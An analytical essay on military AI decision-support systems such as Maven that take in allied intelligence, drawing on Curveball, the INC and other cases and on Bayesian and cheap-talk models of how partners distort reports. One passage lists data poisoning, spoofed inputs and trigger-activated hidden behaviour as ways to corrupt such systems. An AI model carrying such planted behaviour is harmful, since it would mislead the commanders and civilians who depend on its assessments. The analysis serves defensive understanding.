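# AI decision systems that rely on allied sources with reasons to mislead

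## Allied sources and how their data reach an AI system

Intelligence services trade information because none of them can collect everything. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) describes a typical bargain in which the United States gives South Korea intercepted signals in return for reports from human sources. For most of the history of such bargains, an analyst read whatever arrived. Much of it now goes first into a decision-support system, which is software that processes many streams of data and gives people assessments, rankings or recommendations. The partner that sent the data often gains or loses by the decision that follows. Analysts have long had to judge how far to believe such partners, and the people who build and run this software now face the same problem. Most of the evidence available to them comes from intelligence work done by people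 or from general experiments with AI, because governments publish very little about how their own systems handle allied data.

An allied source, or partner, is a government, service, company or armed group that supplies data under a cooperative arrangement and has its own interest in how the receiver uses them. The arrangement may be a treaty such as NATO's or a coalition that lasts for one campaign. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study of how AI strains military alliances, notes that treaties bring obligations and a degree of trust that looser coalitions usually lack. Even treaty allies have their own priorities and leaders who answer to their own voters, so they can want to win the same war but disagree about which buildings to bomb. A partner feed is whatever a partner supplies, which may be written reports, sensor data, watchlist entries, or examples for training a model.

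Strategic distortion means shaping a report to influence the receiver's decision, which biases it towards what the partner wants. Honest error has no such aim. For example, a partner with a poor camera will mistake lorries for missile launchers about as often when the mistake hurts its interests as when it helps them, and a receiver who keeps records can measure the error rate and allow for it. But a service that has feared its neighbour for decades may interpret every ambiguous photograph as a threat and believe everything it writes, so its reports can have the same bias without any lying. Intent rarely shows in the data, so anyone running a system does better to look for bias.

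Unlike an enemy who plants forged documents to make the receiver fail, a partner usually wants the receiver to succeed at a goal the partner has chosen. Most of what a partner sends will therefore be true, and much of it valuable, which makes the occasional distorted item hard to find.

Suppose a partner wants a warehouse destroyed because a rival group uses it, but the receiving government will strike only if the building holds missile parts. The partner can distort its reporting in four ways.

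- Inventing: it reports a delivery of missile parts that never took place.
- Exaggerating: it saw one crate of components and writes "a stockpile".
- Selecting: it has fifty photographs of the loading dock and sends the four that show military trucks.
- Withholding: it knows that the owners emptied the building last week and keeps quiet.

A partner that invents or exaggerates information puts a false statement on record, and somebody may check it. A partner can also mislead by selecting or withholding information while sending only accurate items, and software that tests each item separately will pass them all.

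A partner service can pass on a dishonest informant's story in good faith while hiding who the informant is. Germany's foreign intelligence service did this with Curveball, the Iraqi whose invented weapons laboratories figured in the American case for war in 2003. Services normally protect their informants' identities. Under originator control, also called the third-party rule, a receiver may not pass on shared intelligence or expose its source without the supplier's consent. American documents covered by the rule are marked ORCON. The rule exists because informants may be killed if their names leak, and a service that cannot protect its informants will soon lose them.

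The same rule prevents the receiver from questioning the informant or showing the report to another service that might know him, so the receiver ends up giving him credit for the partner's good record, which he did nothing to earn. Partners also share less detail because they fear leaks. Byman finds that exchanges among many countries often produce overly broad reports without the detailed intelligence behind them. A former intelligence official told him that sharing raw material is valuable because it lets agencies "check each other's homework".

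A receiver that suspects the partner itself has to ask what the partner wants. When the partner is passing on an informant's story, the partner's motives may not matter, and the receiver needs to know how well the partner tested the informant and how much of that testing it will disclose. Both problems can occur together when a partner doesn't want to check closely an informant whose story suits it.

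### Why ordinary security does not catch it

Computer security mainly guards against strangers and impostors by verifying who sent a message, checking whether anyone altered it on the way, and controlling who may read it. NATO runs its own version of the Maven Smart System, the American military platform described below. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that the director is proud of how it manages identity-based access and the need to know. Such controls keep out a spy with a stolen password, but they don't stop a partner from sending exaggerated reports through a valid account on a secure line.

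Writing on the safety of military AI mostly assumes that the threat comes from an adversary. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways an adversary might deliberately corrupt such software, which include poisoning the training data, feeding in spoofed sensor readings, and planting hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A partner could supply skewed training data or misleading inputs in much the same way. However, the usual response to an adversary is to find the channel and close it, which may not suit a partner whose data the system relies on.

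Receivers want to keep getting a partner's intelligence. Byman writes that Estonia's service has many Russian speakers and a long focus on Russia, and that some allies keep officials in Iran or North Korea, where direct American access is limited or non-existent. Such access can take years to build, so a receiver who cuts off a partner in a crisis cannot quickly replace it. The exchange also runs in both directions and supports the wider alliance, so accusing a partner of lying risks more than the loss of one feed. Suspicion is mutual, and one of the trust problems Byman lists is the fear that the United States will use its own intelligence to manipulate allies' decisions.

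Close partnerships can also obscure who supplied a report. The United States and Britain belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They cooperate so closely on intercepted signals that, according to a senior British official quoted by Byman, customers in the two capitals seldom know which country produced an item. This is a sign of success between two services with similar interests, but it also means that a reader must identify a report's supplier before discounting the report for that supplier's interests.

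### The path of a partner feed

The best-documented system in service is the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that American commanders use to find and strike targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and the data company Palantir then took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a Georgetown University study, defines decision-support systems by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. Those functions show reasonably well where a partner's report about the warehouse would go.

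The software first takes in the text, links it to imagery, position tracking, older intelligence reports and perhaps social media about the same place, and adds it to a knowledge base that it keeps up to date. It then generates material for particular users. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a suspected target in live video, and language models help analysts query documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An artillery officer might get a prioritized list of likely threats and the units best placed to engage them. Users can also build their own displays.

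An officer who selects the warehouse can compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Once a person approves, the software automates the orders and connects to the Army system that controls artillery, so nobody has to retype the target. It also shares the picture with other authorised users, subject to release rules. One Maven tool tracks the rules on disclosure to foreigners and sends releasable products to partner networks, so a partner could in principle receive an American map that includes its own claim.

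The partner's influence enters at the first of these steps, while people decide near the last. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. If this applies to a partner feed, the officer may never read the partner's sentence and may see only a symbol or a ranking that it contributed to.

Maven's scale makes it unlikely that people read most of what goes in. American forces in the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. According to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations by region or function) held licences by early 2026. A Pentagon official says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000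 users, by extrapolating from a count of 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that usage doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, gives the officials' figure of about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 15,000 analysts, each reading 400 pages a day.

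In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reports 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about one every four minutes, and a peak of about 20 billion tokens (word fragments that language models process) in a single day. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school at Minab and killed at least 175 people, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date.

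CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour. Its strongest evidence is a series of exercises in which about 20 soldiers matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in 2003. This comparison doesn't show how often the targets were correct. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, and Defense One (2026) warns that the rush to deploy AI threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. None of these sources tests how Maven performs when a partner slants its reports.

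NATO acquired its version in 2025, integrated 15 systems in under a year, and by design draws data from all participating nations. Wentling (2026) reports in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* that the 32 members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026), a Georgetown report on allied use of such software, lists lack of trust in coalition partners as an obstacle to adoption, along with incompatible technical standards and political limits on sharing.

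The Pentagon has not made public how much allied data the American system holds, and the published figure of 179 sources is not broken down by supplier. Outsiders cannot tell whether a partner's report is still labelled with its origin after the software merges it with other material, whether an officer can see that label, or whether the system gives less weight to reports from a partner with a stake in the outcome. It is also not public which strikes in Iran, if any, relied on a partner's claim. When Breaking Defense asked what all the activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who study Maven closely, say that classification limits what they know about systems in use. Statements about how Maven treats allied data are therefore inferences from its general design.

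### What a partner's "yes" is worth

A receiver can still work out how much weight to give a partner's report. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. It requires a starting estimate, called the prior, and a measure of how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

Return to the warehouse. Before any report arrives, other evidence puts the probability that it holds missile parts at 10%. The receiver asks a partner, and the partner says yes. Assume for now that the partner is honest but fallible: it says yes in 80% of the cases where the parts are there and in 10% of the cases where they are not. (These are illustrative numbers. Nobody hands a real receiver such rates.)

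Now imagine 1,000 warehouses like this one. In 100 of them there are missile parts, and the partner says yes to 80. The other 900 have none, and the partner wrongly says yes to 90. That makes 170 yeses, of which 80 are right, and 80 out of 170 is 47%. As a formula:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The answer is lower than the 80% or so that people often expect because warehouses without missile parts are nine times as common as warehouses with them, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many false yeses.

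The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the report in one number: how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Bayes' rule then takes a short form in odds, the chance for a claim set against the chance against it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, which is again 47%. A "no" from the same partner has a likelihood ratio of 20% to 90%, about 0.22, and would lower the estimate from 10% to 2.4%.

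The 10% false alarm rate in this calculation already covers honest error by the partner's cameras, informants and analysts, and it holds steady as long as the partner reports what it believes. Strategic distortion raises that rate, because a partner that wants the warehouse destroyed will say yes more often when the building is empty. The true ratio then falls, and a system that still uses 8 will give too much weight to every yes from that partner. If the partner would say yes whatever it had seen, the ratio is 1, and the estimate should stay at its starting value of 10%.

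## Where the checks failed in past cases

A receiver can estimate how often a partner gives a false yes only by checking some of its claims. It can question the informant, compare his story with photographs, or ask another service for its assessment of him. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials tried versions of all these checks, and several produced correct results. The people who wrote the estimates and speeches either never received those results or explained them away.

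Iraq is the best-documented case because a presidential commission and the Senate's intelligence committee later read the internal messages and interviewed the people involved. Those people worked without AI, so any lesson for a decision-support system is an inference.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, his request led automatically to interviews with the authorities, including Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. Alwan told the BND that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories on trailers, which it could move to evade United Nations inspectors. He said that he had managed the project, that one factory had started work as early as 1997, and that he had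 been present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers.

The BND questioned Alwan itself and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collected reports from human sources. Alwan spoke Arabic and English, the BND's interpreters translated his words into German, and American officers translated the German into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Americans sent out almost 100 reports from Alwan, whom they code-named Curveball. The BND would not let them question him, saying that he would refuse to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English.

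Nobody on the American side tested him as a source. Defense HUMINT saw its job as passing on his information and left analysts to judge whether it was credible. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre, WINPAC, checked what they could from their desks. His details fitted earlier intelligence, satellite photographs showed buildings where he said they were, and contractors found that his design for a mobile factory would work. These results persuaded the analysts, although a liar with his background would probably have passed the same tests. A chemical engineer can describe a workable plant that nobody has built, and a man who has visited a site can describe its buildings without knowing what goes on inside. Such tests have a likelihood ratio not far above 1, in the terms of the warehouse example.

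Warnings about Curveball began in May 2000, when a Pentagon specialist on loan to the CIA met him to find out whether he had ever been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The examination was inconclusive, but the specialist noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. He mentioned this informally at the CIA, and WINPAC's analysts heard about it. Early in 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. WINPAC saw those messages, but analysts at other agencies did not.

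In the same year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs contradicted part of the story. The photographs showed a wall across the route the trailers supposedly took in and out of one site. The analysts set the problem aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool American satellites. Iraq had a record of hiding things, so the idea was not absurd, but the same reasoning could explain away any photograph that contradicted the informant. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

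Official assessments became more confident as these doubts accumulated. In December 2000, American analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American agencies jointly expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject and the others one each. They also described him as a credible defector, apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible.

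At about the time the estimate went to press, the head of the CIA division that dealt with Germany asked a BND representative over lunch for access to the informant, Curveball. By the division chief's account, the German replied that a meeting would be a waste of time because Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief told three CIA offices, but he thought the news was "no big deal" because he assumed the biological weapons case had other support.

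The BND officially stood by the reports while some of its officers privately doubted them. Joschka Fischer, then Germany's foreign minister, later said that his country had shared its doubts and had not wanted to withhold relevant information from a NATO partner (Kundnani, 2011). *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) reports that German intelligence officials recalled telling the Americans the information was "not proven". Fischer and the officials were speaking after the war had gone badly, when they had good reason to blame Washington, but the CIA's own messages support them on the main point.

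The argument over Curveball came to a head on 19 December 2002, at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. A manager from the division that dealt with Germany said that nobody had vetted Curveball. She said his reports had improved suspiciously over time, then fallen off once he had the German equivalent of a green card, and that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to the places he described. The WINPAC analyst answered that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst prevailed, and the assistant's summary cited an "exhaustive review" in Curveball's favour and mentioned the doubts only later in the memorandum.

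The next day the BND again refused access but agreed that the Americans could use the information in public if they protected the source. McLaughlin wrote in 2005 that the CIA took this as a sign of German confidence. The permission was weak evidence of confidence, since an ally may well let a larger partner use information it doubts to avoid obstructing that partner. In late January the BND refused to certify the information or hand over its interview transcripts, according to the National Security Archive. The CIA's station in Germany reported that no one had been able to verify Curveball's claims and urged the most serious consideration before anyone used them.

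Accounts differ on how far up the warnings went. The division chief told investigators that he had warned McLaughlin in person and had mentioned the problem by telephone to the CIA's director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations Security Council. McLaughlin and Tenet both deny it. McLaughlin says in his defence that nobody wrote the formal notice that would have led to the withdrawal of the reports. He had a reputation to protect, but the records support him on this point, and the doubts never went through an official channel as the reports had.

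On 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech to the Security Council, the specialist who had met Curveball finally put his concerns in an e-mail. A CIA official replied that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning", if the specialist honestly had reservations. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reports no evidence that anyone passed on a warning. In the speech, Powell presented the mobile factories as fact.

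After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began, and that he had been abroad during the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency recalled his reports and concluded that he had probably lied to win permanent asylum. *Misinformed* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that in a 2011 television interview he admitted making everything up and agreed that he had wanted to destroy Saddam Hussein.

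Germany opposed the war, so it had no stake in the decision its data supported. But it did want to protect an informant and avoid embarrassment, and these smaller interests were enough to keep its doubts out of the official record. An AI system reading that record in January 2003 would have found about 100 detailed reports from a trusted ally but very little of the doubt, which people had raised over lunch, in meetings and in messages that stayed inside the CIA.

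### The Iraqi National Congress

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), a US-funded umbrella group of exiles led by Ahmad Chalabi, openly wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein. American agencies had repeatedly warned that hostile intelligence services had penetrated the INC, as Rockefeller (2006) told the Senate in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*. Despite these warnings, the National Security Council decided in July 2002 to renew the group's funding.

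In February 2002 the INC's Washington office introduced a former Iraqi major to the DIA. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons research, which seemed to confirm Curveball's account. The officer who debriefed him thought that he was embellishing and that someone had coached him. The DIA still sent out his report with a note calling him a first-time source "who is considered reliable", partly because he had passed a lie-detector test. It soon broke off contact, and in May it issued a fabrication notice, which warns other agencies that a source has made things up.

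The notice did not withdraw the major's report and was not electronically linked to it. An analyst who opened the report had to remember that a warning existed and recognise that it applied to this source, whose identity was not always clear from the text. By July analysts were using the report again. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech without realising that one of the items came from the major. Ordinary software could have prevented this failure more easily than any other in the Iraq case.

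The estimate also drew on another INC defector, who described a new building for a nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors found no sign of nuclear work there, and American agencies came to believe that he had never visited the building, according to *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* (Kerr, 2006). A third defector gave his debriefers the address and telephone number of a fourth, who he said would confirm his account of a terrorist training camp. The INC arranged for the fourth man to meet a journalist before any American official reached him.

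Whether the INC set out to deceive remains contested. The Senate committee concluded that it had tried to influence American policy by "providing false information through defectors", as quoted in the news report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. Orton (2019), in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*, is sympathetic to the group and cites a dissenting passage that found no indication its sources had lied on purpose. Orton also shows that much of what they supplied was good: they helped American forces avoid bombing hospitals, and their information on Iraq's internal security services proved largely accurate. The two views of the group conflict less than they seem to, because exiles can slant the whole picture by bringing forward only the defectors with useful stories, without telling anyone what to say.

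The INC had little effect on the estimates, and official investigators found no link between it and Curveball. Ferguson suggests there was one because Curveball's brother was an aide to Chalabi, but the Senate committee called the family tie a coincidence. The major mattered mainly because his single report seemed to corroborate Curveball's claims.

### Al-Libi in Egypt

Forged papers about uranium from Niger contributed to the nuclear part of the case for war with Iraq. The claim that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in chemical and biological weapons came mostly from one prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the United States took into custody in early 2002 and then handed to a foreign government. Censors removed the country's name from the Senate Intelligence Committee's published account (2006), but Middle East Eye's *Codename Cuckoo* identifies it as Egypt.

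Al-Libi told the CIA in 2004 that his Egyptian interrogators had asked about al-Qaeda's connections with Iraq, a subject he knew nothing about. They disliked his answers and shut him in a box about 50 centimetres square for some 17 hours. When he still failed to satisfy them, they punched him for 15 minutes. He then invented a story about three al-Qaeda members who had gone to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons, using the names of real people to keep the details straight. The interrogators were pleased and gave him food. A few days later they asked about biological weapons, and he said he could not come up with a lie because he did not understand the term.

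If interrogators punish every no, a prisoner will say yes whether or not he knows anything, so his answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The only account of al-Libi's treatment is his own, given after he had admitted to lying, and an official quoted in *Al-Qaida-Iraq link is tied to coercion claim* said that nobody had corroborated it. But his recantation fits the other evidence, since the Senate committee reported that nothing found in Iraq or learned from other detainees supported his story that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members.

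On 22 February 2002, soon after the CIA circulated al-Libi's claim, DIA analysts noted that he gave no details of the Iraqis, the materials or the place. They thought he was more likely to be "intentionally misleading the debriefers" than to know no more. In June the CIA stated in a paper that Iraq had trained two al-Qaeda associates, but left out that al-Libi did not know the results. In a January 2003 paper, the CIA wrote more carefully that he was in no position to know whether any training had taken place. Two weeks later Tenet told the Senate committee in open session that Iraq had provided the training.

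There is no record of what Egypt stood to gain, but it was holding the prisoner for the United States and probably wanted to please an important ally by getting results. If so, the distortion began with the United States, the receiver of the intelligence, which had sent a man with no information to a service that would not accept that he had none.

### Other partners with something to gain

In 1941 Britain made the false evidence itself, unlike the BND, which passed on a stranger's lie. Germany had bombed London heavily, and the United States was sending aid but staying out of the war. According to Colgate University, Churchill authorised British intelligence to give the Americans a fake letter and a fake map outlining supposed Nazi plans for Central and South America. In October Roosevelt told the public about the "secret map" and asked Congress to repeal restrictions under the Neutrality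 Act. American officials had also acted on the false evidence by making a military cooperation agreement with Bolivia. Nobody can tell how much the map would have mattered, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and brought the United States into the war.

The political scientist Danielle Lupton, with Jonathan Brown and Alex Farrington, has used archives in both countries to study why a state would deceive a friend, as Britain did when it gave the Americans a forged map. They argue that personal ties between leaders and between intelligence officers made the Americans readier to believe what they received. Britain also felt let down because Roosevelt had broken a promise to escort British ships. And because British intelligence was stronger, the Americans could not verify the documents and relied on their ally instead. This is one case, and a country in Britain's position might have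 forged the map even if Roosevelt had kept every promise. The explanation of why the Americans believed it is more secure, and it would apply to any receiver that relies on a partner because it cannot check for itself.

In May 1967, Egypt checked a Soviet warning, found no evidence for it, and continued its military response anyway. Soviet officials had told the Egyptians that Israel was massing ten or more brigades on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, began moving troops into the Sinai desert and sent his chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, to Syria to check. Fawzi studied air photographs and found no sign of the brigades, and United Nations observers saw none either. Nasser still had the UN peacekeepers removed and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June, Israel attacked and destroyed most of his air force on the ground. The warning was false, but historians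 disagree about why the Soviet Union gave it. The Soviet Union wanted to protect a friendly government in Syria, and an Egyptian army in the Sinai would have made Israel more hesitant to attack it. Some historians believe that Soviet officials misread Israeli threats and passed on an honest mistake, and a few argue that Moscow wanted a war. Nasser also had his own reasons to act, since Arab rivals had mocked him for sheltering behind the UN, so Fawzi's report was of little use to him once he had started.

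In May 2010, an American strike killed Jabir al-Shabwani, the deputy governor of Yemen's Marib province. He had reportedly gone to meet members of al-Qaeda to persuade them to surrender. His tribe attacked an oil pipeline in revenge. The following year, American officials anonymously alleged to journalists that the Yemeni government had supplied intelligence for the strike without mentioning that Shabwani would be there. Some of them suspected that President Ali Abdullah Saleh's circle had used the United States to get rid of a political rival. Yemen denied the allegation, and confusion between agencies would also explain the facts. Even if the allegation is true, everything the Yemenis sent may have been accurate, including the report that al-Qaeda members would be at the meeting.

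The strike near Galkayo, in Somalia, on 28 September 2016 is similar, though the suspected deception was an outright lie. The city is split between two rival regional states, Puntland in the north and Galmudug in the south. American forces were supporting Puntland's troops, and the Pentagon first announced that it had killed fighters from al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that both states were fighting. Galmudug replied that the dead were its own soldiers and accused Puntland of tricking the Americans. American investigators later accepted that the men were local militia, not al-Shabaab, and put the number killed at ten. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) gives a figure of up to 22 friendly dead. No public evidence shows that Puntland lied. The Americans described the strike as self-defence during a firefight, and soldiers under fire can easily mistake one armed group for another. But Puntland stood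 to gain from weakening Galmudug, its rival for the city. AI had no part in the strike, since Maven did not reach Somalia until December 2017.

### Accurate warnings that allies doubted

A receiver who studies only these cases might wrongly decide to discount every partner with a motive to mislead. Several European governments made a similar mistake before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

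From November 2021 the United States and Britain warned, in private and in public, of a Russian attack on Ukraine. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes a running commentary that included satellite images of the Russian build-up, assessments of invasion plans, and warnings that Russia would stage a pretext. Both governments were using intelligence to influence the people who received it, since they hoped to deter Russia and wanted their allies to prepare a response. Their warnings were nevertheless correct, including about the likely timing.

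French and German intelligence doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. France's chief of the defence staff said afterwards that French analysts had expected the conquest to be so damaging to Russia that it would choose another course. The head of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ukraine's government had also played down the danger in public.

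The disagreement was mostly about intentions, because everyone could see the troops. French analysts were right that the war would cost Russia a great deal, but wrong to assume that President Vladimir Putin saw it that way. Dylan and Maguire presume, without citing interviews with the officials concerned, that many people remembered the warnings about Iraqi weapons and took the new warnings for another case of intelligence distorted for political purposes. Their explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the Curveball affair not only led people to believe false reports at the time but also made them doubt accurate ones later.

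Sceptical allies who remembered Iraq would have done better to ask what evidence would distinguish a real invasion from a bluff. Tanks on a border are consistent with both. Large-scale deployments of field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition are much more probable if an army intends to fight, so their likelihood ratio is high whatever the motives of the government that points them out. Some of this evidence was visible in commercial satellite images, which allies could examine without trusting Washington. Such a test is harder to find when the claim concerns work inside a laboratory or a leader's private decision, as some of Israel's warnings about Iran did in 2025 and 2026.

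The table lists the checks that might have changed each outcome. The judgements in the last column benefit from hindsight, and those on Marib and Galkayo depend on unproven allegations.

| Case | Form of distortion | Missing check | Possible at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball, 2000–2003 | The informant invented his story, and the BND kept its doubts out of the official channel | Questioning him directly, and attaching the known doubts to his reports | Germany refused direct questioning until 2004; the CIA could have attached the doubts |
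| INC major, 2002 | Invention, with suspected coaching | Linking the fabrication notice to his report | Yes |
| Al-Libi, 2002–2003 | Invention, under torture by his own account | Sending the DIA's doubts along with the claim, and questioning him away from his captors | Yes for the doubts; questioning him elsewhere would have meant taking him back |
| British map, 1941 | Invention by the partner | Independent intelligence on German plans | Hardly, because the Americans depended on Britain |
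| Soviet warning, 1967 | A false report; intent disputed | None: Fawzi looked and found no brigades, but Nasser carried on | Yes, Egypt made the check within days |
| Marib, 2010 | Alleged withholding | Asking someone outside Saleh's government who would be at the meeting | Perhaps, at the risk of alerting the targets |
| Galkayo, 2016 | Alleged invention about who the men were | Asking Galmudug where its soldiers were | Probably before the operation; hardly during a firefight |
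| Ukraine, 2022 | None that mattered; receivers discounted accurate warnings | Asking which preparations a bluff would not need | Yes, partly from commercial satellite images |

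## Working out what a partner wants and how far to believe it

In 2002 American officials knew that the Iraqi National Congress wanted them to remove Saddam Hussein. In 2022 French and German officials knew that Washington wanted its allies to prepare for a Russian invasion. Knowing the motive helped neither group much, because how far to discount a claim also depends on what the partner would lose if someone exposed a false report, and on whether it could have kept quiet instead. Since the early 1980s economists have studied such situations in mathematical models of an informed sender and a receiver who must act. The models are much simpler than any real alliance, but they show which facts about a partner matter most.

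### Mapping a partner's interests

Before a partner reports on a subject, someone who knows the partner writes down which decision it prefers and how strongly, what it would lose if caught lying, and what it could withhold.

The first entry depends on how far the partner's wishes would differ from the receiver's if both knew the same facts. A good test is to ask what the partner would want if its claim were false. A partner that would want the warehouse left alone if it were empty has the same interest as the receiver, however much it hates the rival group, but one that would want the building destroyed either way has a reason to mislead.

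How much a partner risks by lying depends on how likely the lie is to be exposed, as well as on the penalty. The United States would have risked a lot by faking its warnings about Ukraine, because everyone would see within months whether Russia had invaded. If Yemeni officials did hide the deputy governor's presence at the meeting in Marib, they risked much less, since nobody could easily prove what they had known.

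A single trust score for a whole country would miss how much its wishes vary between subjects. Byman reports that some South Koreans claim Washington knowingly passed on a false report that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the real supplier was Pakistan, to keep Seoul afraid of the North. Byman also cites South Korean reports that Washington held back detailed intelligence in 1996, when North Korea sent commandos south by submarine, to stop tensions from rising. If both claims are true, the United States wanted South Korea alarmed in one case and calm in the other. South Korea could hardly check, since by one 2016 estimate 85% of its signals and imagery intelligence on the North came from the United States.

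People within a partner can also want different things. In the Curveball affair, the German government, its intelligence service and the informant each had their own aims, so each needs a separate entry. Even the informant's aim is disputed. The CIA pointed to asylum, but *Trust in Interstate Intelligence Sharing* (Dover, 2020) attributes his story to a wish to see Saddam's regime fall.

The table applies the method to the warehouse and to three earlier cases. The entries are judgements, and those for the warehouse are invented.

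| Partner and subject | Decision it prefers | How strongly | Cost of a caught lie | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse partner, on its rival's stores | A strike, whatever the building holds | Strongly | Moderate: it needs the receiver's weapons | Photographs; news that the owners have left |
| Same partner, on ships in a distant port | None | Not at all | Moderate, with nothing to gain | Little |
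| Britain, on German plans for the Americas, 1941 | American entry into the war | Very strongly | High, but the Americans could hardly check | Its real knowledge of German plans |
| Germany's BND, on Curveball, 2002 | None on Iraq; it wanted to keep its informant and avoid embarrassment | Moderately | Low while its doubts stayed unofficial | Its doubts and the interview transcripts |
| United States, on Russian plans, 2022 | Allied preparation for war | Strongly | High: events would soon expose it | The sources behind its warnings |

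Most information about what a partner wants comes from public statements, past requests and knowledge of the partner's politics. Some governments also spy on their partners. Dover recounts an American and German operation that used compromised cipher machines to read the communications of friendly states, including NATO members. He suggests that Germany may have left it because the consequences of being caught spying on its European partners had become too serious. A written list of allies' reasons to lie would also embarrass the receiver if it leaked, so the receiver has to restrict who can read it while still letting the software use it.

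### How much a biased partner can convey

Suppose a partner's border is under threat, and the receiver must decide what share of its air-defence reserve to send. The right share, *m*, lies between 0 and 1. The partner knows it, and the receiver regards every value as equally likely. If the receiver sends *y*, the two sides suffer these losses:

receiver's loss = (*y* − *m*)²

partner's loss = (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

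Squaring the error makes large errors count much more than small ones. The partner's bias is *b*, so a partner with a bias of 0.05 always wants the receiver to send 5 percentage points more than the receiver would choose with full knowledge. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give the example of a manager who wants to invest more than the shareholders do.

The partner can send any message without direct penalty, and the receiver can't check any of them. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* what happens when both sides understand the situation and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

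Exact numbers are not credible when the partner gains by inflating them. If the receiver believed them, a partner facing a true value of 0.30 would report 0.35. If the receiver expected this and subtracted 0.05, the partner would report 0.40, and so on without end. Vague messages can remain credible because they make exaggeration risky. If the only words available are "low", "moderate" and "severe", a partner that wants slightly more help may get far too much by choosing the next word up.

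The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of the range that message covers. At the boundary between two ranges, the partner must be indifferent between the two messages, so the share it wants must lie halfway between the receiver's two answers. Each range must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

With a bias of 1/20, each range is therefore 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges of widths 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 fill the scale from 0 to 1, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges can't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the others would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, so there can be at most three distinct messages. The receiver answers them with 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73.

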